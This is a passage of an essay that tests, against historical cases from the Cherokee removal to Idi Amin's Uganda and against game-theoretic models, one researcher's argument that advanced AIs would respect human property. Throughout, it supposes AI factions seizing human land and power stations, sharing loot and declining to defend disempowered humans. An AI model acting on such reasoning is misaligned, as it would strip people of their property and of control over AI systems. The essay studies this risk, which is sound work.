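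Spanish lawyers and theologians took the question of ownership seriously, but this didn't help the owners much. From 1513 the Crown required conquistadors, before they attacked, to read out a document explaining Spain's claim to the Americas. It was in Spanish, and Winter notes that they often read it at night to sleeping villages. In a lecture of 1539, the theologian Francisco de Vitoria rejected several of Spain's arguments and concluded that the Indians were the true owners of their territory, even if they were sinners or unbelievers. But he also thought Spaniards had a right to travel, trade and preach there, and could rule the inhabitants to protect innocent people from practices such as human sacrifice. According to Winter, these exceptions became the basis of a very popular official defence of the conquest, and Spain, as the stronger side, decided when they applied.

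Princes in India kept more than most conquered people in the Americas did. When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 princely states still covered roughly two-fifths of the subcontinent. Their rulers collected revenue and ran most internal affairs under British supervision. Assadi's example is Hyderabad, whose royal family kept its lands and titles throughout British rule and lost the state only when India invaded in 1948. One practical reason for British restraint was that ruling through local princes required far fewer British officials.

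Other princes lost everything they ruled. Under Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, the East India Company annexed states such as Satara and Jhansi when their rulers died without a natural heir, refusing to recognise their adopted sons. In 1856 it annexed Awadh, its ally for several decades, on the grounds that the king governed badly. A large rebellion broke out the next year. The British Crown then took over from the Company, promised to honour its treaties with the remaining princes, and soon agreed to recognise adopted heirs.

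The change of policy supports Assadi's view that seizures can frighten others into resisting, and that a ruler can learn from this. But many of the people alarmed by the annexations were armed, and the British needed the loyal princes to help govern. After independence, the princes had neither advantage. India had promised them annual allowances in return for joining the new state and wrote the promise into its constitution, but abolished the allowances in 1971.

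### From purchase to removal in the United States

In North America, British colonists and later the United States mostly claimed to buy land rather than seize it. The law professor Stuart Banner argues in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) that these transfers were neither simply voluntary nor simply forced, and that the balance of power decided how each struggle ended. The historian Eric Foner's 2006 review, which has the same title, explains Banner's account of how that balance changed.

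The early settlers were too weak to drive the Indians out, and Britain was competing with France for Indian allies, so it made sense to pay for land. In 1763 Britain closed all land west of the Appalachians to settlers. George Washington had his agents secretly acquire land there anyway, but even he paid the Indians for it. Around this time, one colonial dealer complained that Indians had become so "cunning and tenacious of their property" that it was hard to buy land without overpaying.

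After independence, the American government claimed that most Indians had forfeited their land by siding with Britain. This led to expensive fighting, and a member of Congress pointed out that winning the Indians' goodwill would be much cheaper than paying soldiers to kill them. By the 1790s the government was buying land again. It respected Indian property largely because the owners could make taking it expensive.

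Indian rights became weaker as this danger faded. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that Indians had a right to occupy their land but were not its full owners, and that private buyers could not get a valid title from them. Indians could therefore sell only to the government. Having only one possible buyer can lower the price a seller gets. If the owner of a house worth €300,000 may sell it only to the local council, the council can offer €100,000 and wait until the owner needs the money.

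Foner thinks Banner plays down the role of force, since many of the sales followed defeats. After American troops won the Battle of Fallen Timbers in 1794, the losing tribes sold most of Ohio and Indiana. In 1814 Andrew Jackson made the defeated Creeks give up much of Georgia and Alabama. Foner regards such treaties as conquest in legal form, and notes that Banner gives no figures for his claim that whites bought much more land than they conquered. Any such figure would depend on whether sales by people who had just lost a war counted as purchases. But Foner and Banner agree that purchases became more coercive as white Americans became more powerful.

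Assadi accepts that the United States took far more from the Indians than most conquerors take, but argues that it acted against its own interests. He contrasts Jackson, who became president in 1829, with Thomas Jefferson, president from 1801 to 1809. Jefferson wanted Indians to give up hunting and adopt more productive farming. Assadi says they would then need perhaps a tenth of their land and could sell the rest for ploughs, training and secure borders. Jackson broke existing agreements and forced whole tribes to move west. Assadi believes this made other tribes much less willing to trust the United States, and so prolonged the Indian wars.

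The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. Foner points out that many Indians had been farming for centuries before Jefferson offered to teach them. In 1802, Jefferson's administration promised Georgia to end Indian ownership of land there as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. The next year, Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians fall into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay it off.

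Assadi called Jefferson's plan a "semi-coerced sale" and told Filan that it was economically rational, though not necessarily just. This is a large concession, because if a rational and far-sighted power would still pressure its weaker neighbours into giving up nine-tenths of their land, property owners have plenty to fear from rational AIs.

It's also hard to show that the United States acted against its own interests by removing the tribes. Removal led to a war with the Seminoles from 1835 to 1842, in which Foner says about 1,500 American soldiers and a similar number of Seminoles died. But cotton planters gained some of the most valuable farmland in the country, and tribes further west kept signing treaties for decades, perhaps because they had few alternatives.

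Even if the country as a whole lost, the people demanding removal may have gained. To use invented figures, suppose a seizure gives Georgians land worth $10 million and costs the country $15 million in later wars. If Georgians pay only a tenth of that cost, they gain $8.5 million overall. A faction of AIs could have the same reason to rob humans and leave other AIs to deal with the consequences.

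Assadi said he hoped AIs would police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan answered that it would have been hard for the United States to police Andrew Jackson. Assadi agreed, and blamed a bad political system or voters with bad preferences. But anyone whose argument relies on AIs having good institutions needs to explain why they would have them.

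### The Cherokee inside the law

The Cherokee are the hardest case for the idea that a shared legal system protects the weak, because they did almost everything such a system could require. They farmed with ploughs and ran mills, and the richest owned plantations and slaves, like their white neighbours. They had written laws and their own script. In 1827 they adopted a constitution modelled on that of the United States, and in 1828 they started a newspaper. The federal government had also guaranteed their land by treaty.

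Georgia responded by declaring that its own laws applied on Cherokee land and that the Cherokee government had no authority. It also barred Indians from testifying against whites in its courts, so a Cherokee farmer could not give evidence against a white neighbour who stole his cattle. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president offer tribes land in the West in exchange for their homelands. The House of Representatives approved it by only 102 votes to 97.

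The Cherokee then won in court. Georgia had imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and kept Worcester in prison until the following year. Jackson's government did nothing to protect the Cherokee from the state, which gave their land to white citizens by lottery.

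In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without their government's approval, signed a treaty selling the nation's homeland for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. Most of the nation opposed the treaty, but the Senate ratified it with one more vote than it needed. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the people who had refused to go. Of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee who made the journey west, perhaps 4,000 died.

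Assadi could reply that the Cherokee never fully belonged to the American system. They were a separate nation and could not vote in American elections, whereas he imagines AIs joining a system that humans built and already belong to. This difference might make humans harder to exclude, but a legal system can change its membership rules. Georgia took away Cherokee rights by passing ordinary laws, and AIs that controlled a legislature could do the same to humans.

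There is also little evidence that white owners began to fear for their own property. Americans bought record amounts of public land in the mid-1830s, while the government was removing the southern tribes. If settlers had reasoned as Assadi expects AIs to, they should have become more cautious. They apparently saw Indian titles as clearly different from their own, as the exclusion argument predicts. But settlers had no reason to think they would ever become Cherokee, while an AI might expect to become obsolete.

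### How much land the tribes kept

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) gave the first estimates of land loss for nearly all the tribes in the contiguous United States. The estimates compare each tribe's earliest documented territory with its present land, using a combination of treaties, court records, government surveys and tribes' own maps.

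| Measure | Historical | Present day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land with at least one tribe on it | 7.0 million km² | 0.43 million km² | 93.9% |
| Total of all tribes' territories, counting shared land once for each tribe | 54.9 million km² | About 0.6 million km² | 98.9% |

These averages include many total losses. Farrell and colleagues found that 42.1 percent of the tribes have no land today that the federal government or a state recognises. The tribes that still have land hold an average of 2.6 percent of their former area, and half of them hold no more than 0.4 percent. The new land gets less rain and more days of extreme heat than the old, and is less likely to have oil or gas underneath. It is also flatter and lower, which can make farming easier.

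The figures are approximate. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county as historical territory if a tribe had lived in any part of it, but they measured present land much more precisely, which could exaggerate the loss. They could also have understated it, because some historical territory is probably missing from the records, and their present-day figures include large areas of Oklahoma where tribes own little of the land. These problems are too small to change the conclusion that tribes lost nearly all their land.

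Tribes in the United States lost much of their land after they had stopped being a military threat. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided reservations into private plots for individual Indians and let the government sell the "surplus" to others. Farrell and colleagues cite the usual estimate that tribes lost 90 million acres this way, an area slightly smaller than Montana. *Dams and tribal land loss in the United States* describes further policies that took tribal land in the mid-twentieth century and adds that dam building took additional land.

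The Dawes Act is evidence against the hope that AIs would leave humans alone once humans owned very little. The ninety million acres that Native Americans lost under the Act were less than 5 percent of the country, so the average American gained almost nothing. But the settlers, railways and land dealers who wanted particular plots gained a lot, and they lobbied for the Act. Some AIs might similarly want a particular power station or piece of land that humans owned, even if human property made up only 1 percent of all wealth.

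Foner suggests that the losses were so much greater than in Mexico or Peru because English settlers mainly wanted the Indians' land, whereas the Spanish wanted Indians to work for them and the French traded with them. Most English settlers brought their families to farm the land or bought African slaves. What the colonizers wanted seems to have mattered more than the size of the technological gap. Conquerors have a reason to leave people enough to live on if they need those people's work, but not if they need only their land. If AIs did all the work themselves, they would be in the settlers' position.

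### A treaty in New Zealand and none in Australia

In New Zealand, Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs in 1840 and recognised Māori as owners of the land. In Australia, which it had begun to colonise in 1788, it acted as if nobody owned the continent. People now call this policy *terra nullius*, or "nobody's land", but nobody used the term until at least the 1890s, according to Honest History's *Bain Attwood on the not so terra nullius* (2021).

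Australia was the exception to British policy. In 1768 the government told the explorer James Cook that if he found people on the southern continent, he should take land only with their consent. Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks reported that Australia had very few inhabitants, who grew no crops and showed no interest in anything the British offered to trade. A government committee later asked Banks whether the inhabitants could prevent 500 men from settling there, and he said they certainly could not. When the first governor sailed in 1787, his orders were to land, protect himself from attack and start farming.

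Māori, by contrast, farmed, traded and were formidable in war. The first British settlers among them were scattered traders and missionaries, who had to buy land because they couldn't take it, whereas the first settlers in Australia arrived with a government and soldiers. British officials also believed that only farmers could own land, but the difference in policy quite closely matched the difference in strength.

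The British soon discovered they had been wrong about Australia. The first governor reported far more inhabitants than Cook had described. Bennelong, an Aboriginal man who lived for a time among the colonists, told them that an island near Sydney belonged to him and had belonged to his father. In 1807 a departing governor called Aboriginal people the "real Proprietors of the Soil". But by then the settlers' titles all came from the Crown, and the Crown's title depended on nobody having owned the land before. When investors bought more than half a million acres directly from Aboriginal people in 1835, the government refused to recognise the sale. Australia's highest court did not overturn the doctrine that the land had belonged to nobody until 1992.

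Owners' concern for their own titles can also help the weak. In the 1680s the British government announced that New England land titles derived from Indian sales were worthless. Boston merchants protested that this would mean nobody in the colony owned any land, and the government backed down. The merchants defended an Indian right because their own property depended on it, which is very close to what Assadi expects of AIs. However, they defended only the Indians' right to have sold land, which did little for Indians who wanted to keep the land they had left.

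The same concern makes old seizures hard to reverse. Foner mentions that in 2001 a court awarded the Cayuga Nation $248 million for land that New York had illegally taken two centuries earlier. But an appeals court threw out the award in 2005, partly because such old claims would disrupt the expectations of present owners. If humans lost their property to AIs, every later AI owner might have a reason to oppose giving it back.

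The treaty in New Zealand slowed the loss of Māori land but didn't prevent it. Banner (2000), in *Conquest by Contract*, reports that Māori owned over 60 million acres in 1800 and only 7 million by 1911, a loss of nearly 90 percent. The colonial government confiscated a few million acres after the wars of the mid-nineteenth century, including some from Māori who had not fought against it. The government and settlers bought almost all the other land Māori lost, with contracts as formal as those for a house in England.

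Such large sales should have made Māori rich, but they ended up nearly as poor as Aboriginal Australians. Banner argues that the British kept changing the rules of the market, and that this would have made Māori much poorer even without the foolish sellers or dishonest buyers blamed in older explanations. The British decided who could buy Māori land, who could sell it and who paid to make it ready for sale.

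The treaty gave the Crown the sole right to buy Māori land. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, says this let the government buy cheaply, resell to settlers at a higher price, and use the profits to help pay for more immigration. It adds that the rule was partly meant to protect Māori from private buyers. From 1865 a new court turned customary ownership into individual titles. NZHistory, a government history website, describes the court as settler-controlled. Under individual titles, a buyer could approach members of a community one at a time instead of having to persuade the whole community.

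Later land prices remained low. Thomson, in *Buying the Land, Selling the Land by Richard Boast*, reports Boast's finding that the government paid about £3.5 million for 4.2 million acres between 1890 and 1920, or roughly £0.83 an acre. If Māori had shared the money equally, each would have received about £3 a year.

Of these cases, New Zealand is perhaps the closest to the future Assadi hopes for. The weaker side owned nearly everything at first, the stronger side recognised its titles, and the two lived under one government. Yet the weaker side lost most of the land within about seventy years, mainly through sales under rules the buyers had written.

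### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation made sense for the people who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland about 12,000 years ago. In his account, the small population gradually lost most of its technology, and by 1800 it resembled a human group from half a million years earlier.

That comparison is misleading, because Aboriginal Tasmanians were modern humans with the same natural abilities as the colonists. Archaeologists have found that they stopped eating fish and making bone tools several thousand years ago, but disagree about why. Some early observers claimed that they could not light a fire, but Assadi acknowledges that other researchers dispute this. Either way, the gap between the Tasmanians and the British in weapons, numbers and organisation was enormous.

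In the 1820s colonists spread across Aboriginal hunting grounds with their sheep. The fighting that followed, which historians call the Black War, killed more than 200 colonists and a larger but uncertain number of Aboriginal people. Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828. Two years later he sent more than 2,000 men across the settled districts in a long line, and they captured only two people.

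Arthur had more success with persuasion. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, travelled around the island and convinced most of the survivors to give themselves up. The colony sent about 200 people to Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast. In the interview, Assadi mistakenly called it Baffin Island, which is in the Canadian Arctic. Many of the exiles died of disease, and in 1847 the government moved the remaining 47 to a former convict station near Hobart.

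Robinson's journeys suggest that negotiation was possible, although Assadi says it was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In 1846 several of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur and had kept their side of it. The colonists could evidently make a deal, but the Tasmanians had no way to enforce it.

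He also told Filan that the Tasmanians were "basically extinct", though he mentioned a group descended from Aboriginal women and seal hunters, some of whom had abducted the women. An Aboriginal Tasmanian community exists today, including that group and the descendants of Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island in 1834. In 1995 Tasmania's parliament passed a law returning some land to the community.

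Assadi thinks humans would be safer than the Tasmanians were because the gap between humans and AIs would start smaller and the two would share a property system. Filan pointed out that the gap would presumably become just as large eventually. Assadi agreed, but expected the two sides to have shared a property system for a long time by then. The Cherokee and Māori had shared institutions with their stronger neighbours for decades, but those institutions helped only while the stronger side chose to enforce them.

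In the cases below, conquered peoples more often lost part of their property than all of it, at least when each people is considered as a whole. These cases are well known, not a random sample, so they can't show how often conquerors take everything.

| Case | Gap in capability | Shared legal system | What the weaker side kept, and for how long | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Moderate, but epidemics widened it | Only after the conquest | Some nobles and allies kept lands and titles for centuries; most people owed labour or tribute | Conquerors spare people who help them rule |
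| Peru | Moderate, but epidemics widened it | Only after the conquest | Many communities kept some land but had to send men to the mines until 1812 | People can keep land and still lose their labour |
| Princely India | Moderate | Partly, through treaties | Many rulers kept their states until 1947 or 1948; Britain annexed others | Restraint lasts while the weaker side is useful |
| The Cherokee | Small in farming and law, large in numbers and force | Partly, through treaties and federal courts | Their homeland until 1838, then land in the West | A court victory is worth little without enforcement |
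| All tribes in the contiguous United States | Grew over time | Partly, with weaker rights after 1823 | About 1 to 6 percent of their land today, depending on the measure | Near-total loss can happen gradually and mostly on paper |
| Māori | Moderate at first, then larger | Yes, from 1840 | Less than 12 percent of their land by 1911 | Legal ownership slows the loss, but the stronger side writes the rules |
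| Mainland Australia | Large | British law, without land rights | Almost no legal title until laws returned some land from the 1970s; the highest court recognised their original ownership in 1992 | A false belief about the weak can stay in the law for two centuries |
| Tasmania | Very large | British law, without land rights | No land by the mid-1830s; descendants recovered some from 1995 | Total expropriation can succeed when the victims can't enforce a deal |

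## Whether taking from one group frightens the others

White Americans kept buying land while their government removed the Cherokee, so the seizure did not visibly frighten them. Assadi's argument requires AIs to react differently. If AIs watched humans lose everything and felt no less secure, the only downsides to them of robbing humans would be the fighting and any lost trade. Political scientists have studied the similar question of why people sometimes defend other people's rights against a ruler and sometimes help the ruler violate them.

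### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In its model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups, A and B. He can rob A if B lets him, and can buy B's consent with some of the loot.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, give a version with simple payoffs. If the ruler robs one group, that group loses 6. Half of this is wasted, and the ruler keeps 2 and gives 1 to the other group. Each group then decides whether to challenge him, which costs it 1. A challenge succeeds only if both groups join in, and a successful challenge leaves the ruler with nothing.

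| Ruler's choice | If neither group challenges | If both groups challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Rob nobody | Ruler 6, A 8, B 8 | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 |
| Rob A and pay B | Ruler 8, A 2, B 9 | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 |
| Rob both | Ruler 12, A 2, B 2 | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 |

If they play only once, B gets 9 by letting the ruler rob A and at most 8 by challenging him, so B does nothing. A can't win alone, and a failed challenge would leave it with 1 instead of 2, so it submits too. The same reasoning applies if the ruler robs B and pays A. He can also rob both groups if each expects the other to submit. These three outcomes are the game's equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Leaving everyone alone is not an equilibrium, although it would give the three players 22 in total, compared with 19 when the ruler robs one group.

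Repeating the game makes mutual defence possible. Suppose everyone expects both groups to challenge any robbery. If one group fails to, neither will ever help the other again, and the ruler will rob both in every later round. When he robs A, B can take 9 now and 2 in each later round, or defend A and get 7 now and 8 in each later round. Defending A therefore gives B 2 less today but 6 more in every later round. If B values each round at a fraction p of the one before, it should defend A when 6 × p ÷ (1 − p) is greater than 2, which means p must be above 0.25. Even a very impatient group would meet this condition. The ruler expects to lose everything if he robs anyone, so he leaves both groups alone.

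But the same repeated game has another stable outcome, in which the ruler robs A in every round. Suppose everyone expects him to do this whatever happened in earlier rounds. B gets 9 each time and would get less if it challenged him, and A can't win alone. The ruler gets 8 instead of 6, and he doesn't rob B as well because he expects the two groups to unite if he does. Making B more patient wouldn't help A, because B doesn't expect to be robbed later.

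B has the same wealth and strength in both outcomes, and its expectations about its own future are correct in both. Robbing A frightens B only if B expects the robbery to change what the ruler and A will do later. This agrees with Assadi's view that the security of property is a focal point, but it also means that a rational AI might not be frightened when other AIs rob humans.

Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II and James II had attacked the political rights of the Whigs with support from the rival party, the Tories. The Tories helped to remove James only after he turned on them too. The two parties then agreed on a written list of things a monarch must not do, which made it easier to recognise a violation that both should resist. This is a better precedent for Assadi than Niemöller's story, because the Tories learned in time to save themselves.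 However, the Whigs had already suffered, and they still had enough power to be useful allies.

Humans might not be useful allies to AIs. In the model, B defends A because it will need A's help later. If B could defeat the ruler on its own, he would not dare to rob it, and B could let him rob A without endangering itself. AIs would therefore need some other reason to defend humans who had no power to help them. They might have one if several AI factions depended on each other for protection. The factions might assume that any faction that abandoned humans would abandon anybody, and refuse to defend it. This rule would be stable if every faction expected the others to follow it, but so would a rule that covered only AIs.

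### What people did in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested the game on 522 students in Australia and the United States, including 144 from an earlier experiment. The students played for money in groups of three, and one member of each group was always the ruler. In some sessions, the other two could privately tell each other whether they intended to challenge him. The table gives results after the first 20 rounds.

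| How long the same three people played together | Ruler robbed someone, without messages | Ruler robbed someone, with messages | Both resisted the robbery of one, without messages | Both resisted the robbery of one, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| A random number, expected to be 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
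| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

The victim and the person who shared the loot differed only in how the ruler chose to treat them, and the ruler could reverse their roles in the next round. Fear of being next should therefore have been especially likely to prompt resistance, but the people who shared the loot challenged the ruler only about 10 to 30 percent of the time.

Many rulers punished people who shared the loot but still resisted. In nine of the eight-round games where the ruler robbed someone in at least six rounds, only the person he had paid resisted the first-round robbery. In eight of those nine games, he went on to rob that person instead. Cason and Mui then ran sessions in which they shuffled the players' labels every round, so that the ruler couldn't tell who had resisted. Resistance by people who shared the loot rose from 12.8 to 30.2 percent. Fear of being robbed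 had evidently kept some of them from resisting. An AI that saw a powerful faction rob humans might also decide that it was safest not to annoy that faction.

Private messages helped players resist together a lot more often. When both said they would resist, they did so together in 48 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the type of session. When the player who got a share of the loot didn't promise to resist, they never did so together in more than 4 percent of cases. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, found the same rates of robbery and resistance when groups made each decision instead of individuals.

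AIs may be much better than students at exchanging private messages, which is a reason to expect more resistance from them. But Cason and Mui think some students resisted because they disliked what the ruler was doing and would pay to stop it. An AI that cared only about its own wealth would not have this motive, so it would defend victims less often than these results suggest.

### A ruler and his captains

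In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) explains how cheating one person can cost a ruler everyone's support. In his model, a leader controls an island and its revenue. Rivals attack at random times, and he needs captains to fight them. He promises the captains a share of the revenue, but after a victory he is tempted to keep it all.

If the captains can't talk to each other, the leader can cheat some of them and the rest will go on fighting for him, unaware that his army has shrunk. Potential captains know this, so he can recruit only a small force. He does better if he brings the captains together in a court, where anyone he cheats can complain to the others, who will then all desert. The leader could still cheat and keep the whole revenue, but only until the next rival arrived, because he would have no army to defend him.

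Myerson's condition for the leader to keep his word simplifies to

s ≤ w × c ÷ (c + d)

where s is the share of revenue he has promised to the captains, w is his chance of winning a battle with their help, c is the average number of challenges a year, and d is the yearly rate at which he discounts the future. Suppose he wins 80 percent of battles and discounts the future at 5 percent a year. If a rival arrives every five years on average, he will honour promises worth up to 64 percent of his revenue. If a rival arrives only once a century, the limit falls to 13 percent. A ruler with little to fear from rivals therefore has little reason to care whether his supporters trust him.

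The captains' reaction closely resembles the one Assadi expects from AIs. But Myerson's leader makes his bargain with his "active supporters", not the general population. A captain who hears that the leader has cheated another captain learns something about whether he himself will be paid, but he may learn nothing about that when the leader takes a peasant's cow, particularly if he gets a share of it.

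Myerson's model fits the world of 2100 better than Weingast's, because AIs would do all the fighting and humans would be more like the peasants than the captains. Weingast's model of two groups fits an earlier period better, when humans still ran armies and power stations and an AI faction would need some humans on its side. Mutual defence would therefore protect humans less as they became less useful.

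Gowder (2016), in *The logic of commitment*, describes a similar pattern in ancient Athens. He argues that Athenian law protected poor male citizens as well as rich ones because it took the mass of male citizens to make powerful people obey it. Enforcing the law didn't require women, slaves or resident foreigners, and they did not get equal rights. Gowder expects laws that serve more people to last longer, since more people will defend them after a shock. But he thinks the rule of law helps people keep power they already have and can't give power to those who have none.

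Elites sometimes accept equal laws without being forced to. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, explain this with a model in which everyone benefits from everyone else's effort. If the law can punish elites too, they work harder. This makes cooperation more valuable, and ordinary people work harder in return. The elite may gain enough from this to give up its privileges. AIs would have no such reason to share equal laws with humans who had stopped working.

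Hadfield and Weingast (2014) offer Assadi more support in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*. They argue that ordinary people, not just governments, have to punish rule-breakers, and that people will do this reliably only if the rules are clear, stable and universal. An exception for humans would make AI property law less universal, and AIs might wonder what the next exception would be. But a rule only has to satisfy those who enforce it. If AIs did all the enforcing, a law that covered every AI might be universal enough.

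### Russia after the revolution

Guive Assadi's main historical evidence that insecure property ruins an economy is War Communism, the policy the Bolsheviks followed from 1918 to 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation, seized peasants' grain and banned private trade. Their 1919 programme promised steps towards abolishing money. According to Trotsky, Lenin predicted in 1918 that within six months socialism would prevail and Russia would be the greatest state in the world. Assadi says industrial output fell by about 80 percent and the harvest by 40 percent.

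These figures are roughly right. By the usual estimates, large-scale industry produced about a fifth as much in 1921 as in 1913, while industry as a whole, including small workshops, produced nearly a third as much. Farm output was down about 40 percent.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to War Communism. Russia had been fighting Germany since 1914, and output had fallen by perhaps a fifth before the Bolsheviks took power. The civil war then cut factories off from Ukrainian coal, oil from Baku and cotton from Central Asia. Hungry workers left the cities for the countryside, and drought damaged the harvests of 1920 and 1921. In 1921 Lenin replaced the grain seizures with a tax and allowed private trade again. Farming recovered within about five years, but the war was over by then too, so the recovery doesn't separate the effects of the policy from those of the war.

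The peasants' behaviour is the best evidence that the policy itself did harm. Many planted less once they knew that the government would take whatever they didn't eat, since they had no reason to grow more than their families needed. Most economists would agree with Assadi that taking people's harvests discourages farming.

However, these peasants were reacting to the loss of their own grain. War Communism attacked nearly everyone's property, so it is weak evidence of how owners react when a government robs somebody else. Assadi also mentions Cambodia, but that case has the same limitation because the Khmer Rouge tried to abolish all property there in the 1970s.

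A more relevant case came just before War Communism, in 1917 and 1918, when peasants took over the landlords' estates and the Bolsheviks made this legal. The peasants could have reasoned that a government willing to cancel the landlords' titles might not respect theirs, but they took the land anyway. Within months the government was seizing their grain, and about a decade later it began forcing them onto collective farms. This supports Assadi's warning that expropriation spreads, but it is evidence against his expectation that the bystanders will see it coming.

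### Governments that robbed one group

Several modern governments have taken one group's property while leaving most other owners alone. In 1933, Jews owned about 100,000 businesses in Germany. By 1938, boycotts, threats and discriminatory laws had forced roughly two-thirds of the owners to close or sell, often for far less than the business was worth. The government then forced the remaining owners to sell, and it fined German Jews a billion marks after the pogrom of November 1938.

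Other German owners kept investing. The economy grew quickly, mostly because of rearmament, and competitors and banks profited from the forced sales. Currency controls made it hard to move money abroad, so the lack of capital flight doesn't prove that owners felt safe. But in 1936 and 1937 private investors willingly bought shares in large banks that the state had rescued a few years earlier. They apparently trusted the Nazi government to respect their property while it was robbing Jews.

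Some industrialists should have trusted the Nazi regime less. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had helped finance the Nazis, broke with the regime and fled in 1939, and the government confiscated his fortune. He is a closer parallel to Assadi's AIs than Niemöller is, because he lost property. But most industrialists who cooperated kept their companies, so they may have concluded that they should obey.

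In 1942, the US army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, about two-thirds of them American citizens. Many had only days to dispose of their farms, shops and fishing boats, and buyers paid them very little. The government made it possible for others to take over this property, though it usually didn't take ownership itself. Some white farmers had lobbied for the removal and openly said they wanted to get rid of competitors.

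There is no sign that other Americans became less willing to invest. The booming war economy could have hidden a small effect, but a large panic about property would have been hard to miss. White Californians could see that the order didn't apply to them. Even most German and Italian immigrants kept their homes, though their native countries were also at war with the United States.

Uganda's experience was very different. In August 1972 the dictator Idi Amin gave most of the country's Asians 90 days to leave. At least 50,000 went, and the government handed out more than 5,000 of their businesses, farms and estates, many of them to soldiers and political allies. Shops emptied, factories closed, and sugar production had almost stopped by 1980. The takings also spread to British companies and tea estates, which Amin began to seize before the end of 1972.

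This is weaker support for Assadi than it first appears, because Asians had run much of Uganda's trade and industry, and the new owners often had no idea how to manage what they received. The country would have suffered badly even if every remaining owner had felt safe. Taking property from humans who produced nothing would not disrupt production in this way. Better evidence for Assadi came in the 1990s, when a later government returned thousands of properties, partly to reassure foreign investors. It evidently believed that the seizure of other people's property still worried them.

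### Foreign firms and broken contracts

Foreign companies are a better test, because they can move their money abroad if they become frightened. Wellhausen's *The Shield of Nationality* begins with a fire that killed nine people at a Russian-owned slot-machine hall in Ukraine in May 2009. The government immediately ordered the country's 100,000 gambling establishments to close. Olympic, an Estonian company with 24 casinos there, sent its 655 employees home without pay. A day later, almost half of Ukraine's casinos appeared to be open again, including other branches of the Russian company.

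Wellhausen (2015), in *Investor–State Disputes*, finds that governments can usually break contracts like Olympic's without scaring every foreign investor, contrary to a common view that this fear restrains them. Since 1990, governments across the developing world have broken contracts with multinational companies. Firms from the same country as the victim tend to redirect their investments or leave, but firms from other countries rarely respond in ways that do the government much harm.

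Nationality matters mainly because a firm can judge its own risk by what happens to other firms from its country. Two Estonian companies may rely on the same investment treaty and the same diplomats, and a quarrel between Ukraine and Estonia could hurt them both. Wellhausen writes that when a government breaks its contract with a firm, the firm's compatriots take this as a "forewarning" of their own problems. A German company may reasonably think that the quarrel doesn't affect it, or even hope to win some of the Estonian companies' customers.

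This is probably the most useful evidence on Assadi's premise, and it supports only half of it. Some owners do react when a government robs somebody else, sometimes strongly enough to cost the government money. But most foreign firms don't react, even though the victim is also foreign and deals with the same government. AIs have much less in common with humans than a German company has with an Estonian one. They would be more likely to be frightened if they shared a particular risk with humans, for example because the same treaty protected both or because they too expected to become obsolete.

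Wellhausen also argues that governments can break contracts more freely when their investors come from many different countries, because investors from any one country then make up a smaller part of the economy. This is awkward for Assadi, who hopes for many kinds of AIs because they would find it harder to unite against humans. They might also find it harder to unite in defence of humans or each other. For example, suppose that ten kinds of AIs each own a tenth of the AI economy, and only one kind fears being treated as the humans were. Even if every AI of that kind stopped investing, nine-tenths of the AI economy would carry on.

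### Whether one attempt could start a chain reaction

Filan worried about the opposite problem, that a single attempt at expropriation would frighten AIs too much. An AI that thinks property is collapsing may want to grab what it can before others do, much as people rush to withdraw their savings when they hear a bank is failing. If each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of attempting expropriation, which is Filan's figure, the chance of at least one attempt is about 39 percent even with only 100 independent AIs.

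This makes a first attempt fairly likely, but the danger depends on how many others follow. Suppose each attempt leads to k more on average. If k is 0.5, one attempt leads to an average total of two, counting the original. If k is 0.9, the average total is ten. If k is greater than 1, the attempts can keep multiplying until few AIs are left to join in.

Assadi hopes that AIs would police one another. Suppose that each successful theft inspires two more attempts, but each attempt that the other AIs stop and punish inspires only 0.2. On these invented numbers, k stays below 1 only if the AIs stop more than about 56 percent of attempts. They might manage that when one AI acts alone. It would be much harder if the thieves were powerful or offered the other AIs a share of the loot, as the rulers did in Cason and Mui's experiment.

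The AIs' chances may also not be independent, because a hundred copies of one model would tend to make the same decision in the same situation. The chance that any of them makes an attempt might then be closer to 0.5 percent than 39 percent, but all 100 could join the attempt at once. Policing would work only if there were enough AIs of other kinds to stop them.

Assadi's argument and Filan's worry are in tension. The more sensitive AIs are to precedent, the stronger their reason not to rob humans, but the more likely it is that one reckless theft would start a panic. If AIs hardly reacted to a theft, the fear of setting a precedent would no longer protect humans.

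## Whether AIs would expect to be overtaken themselves

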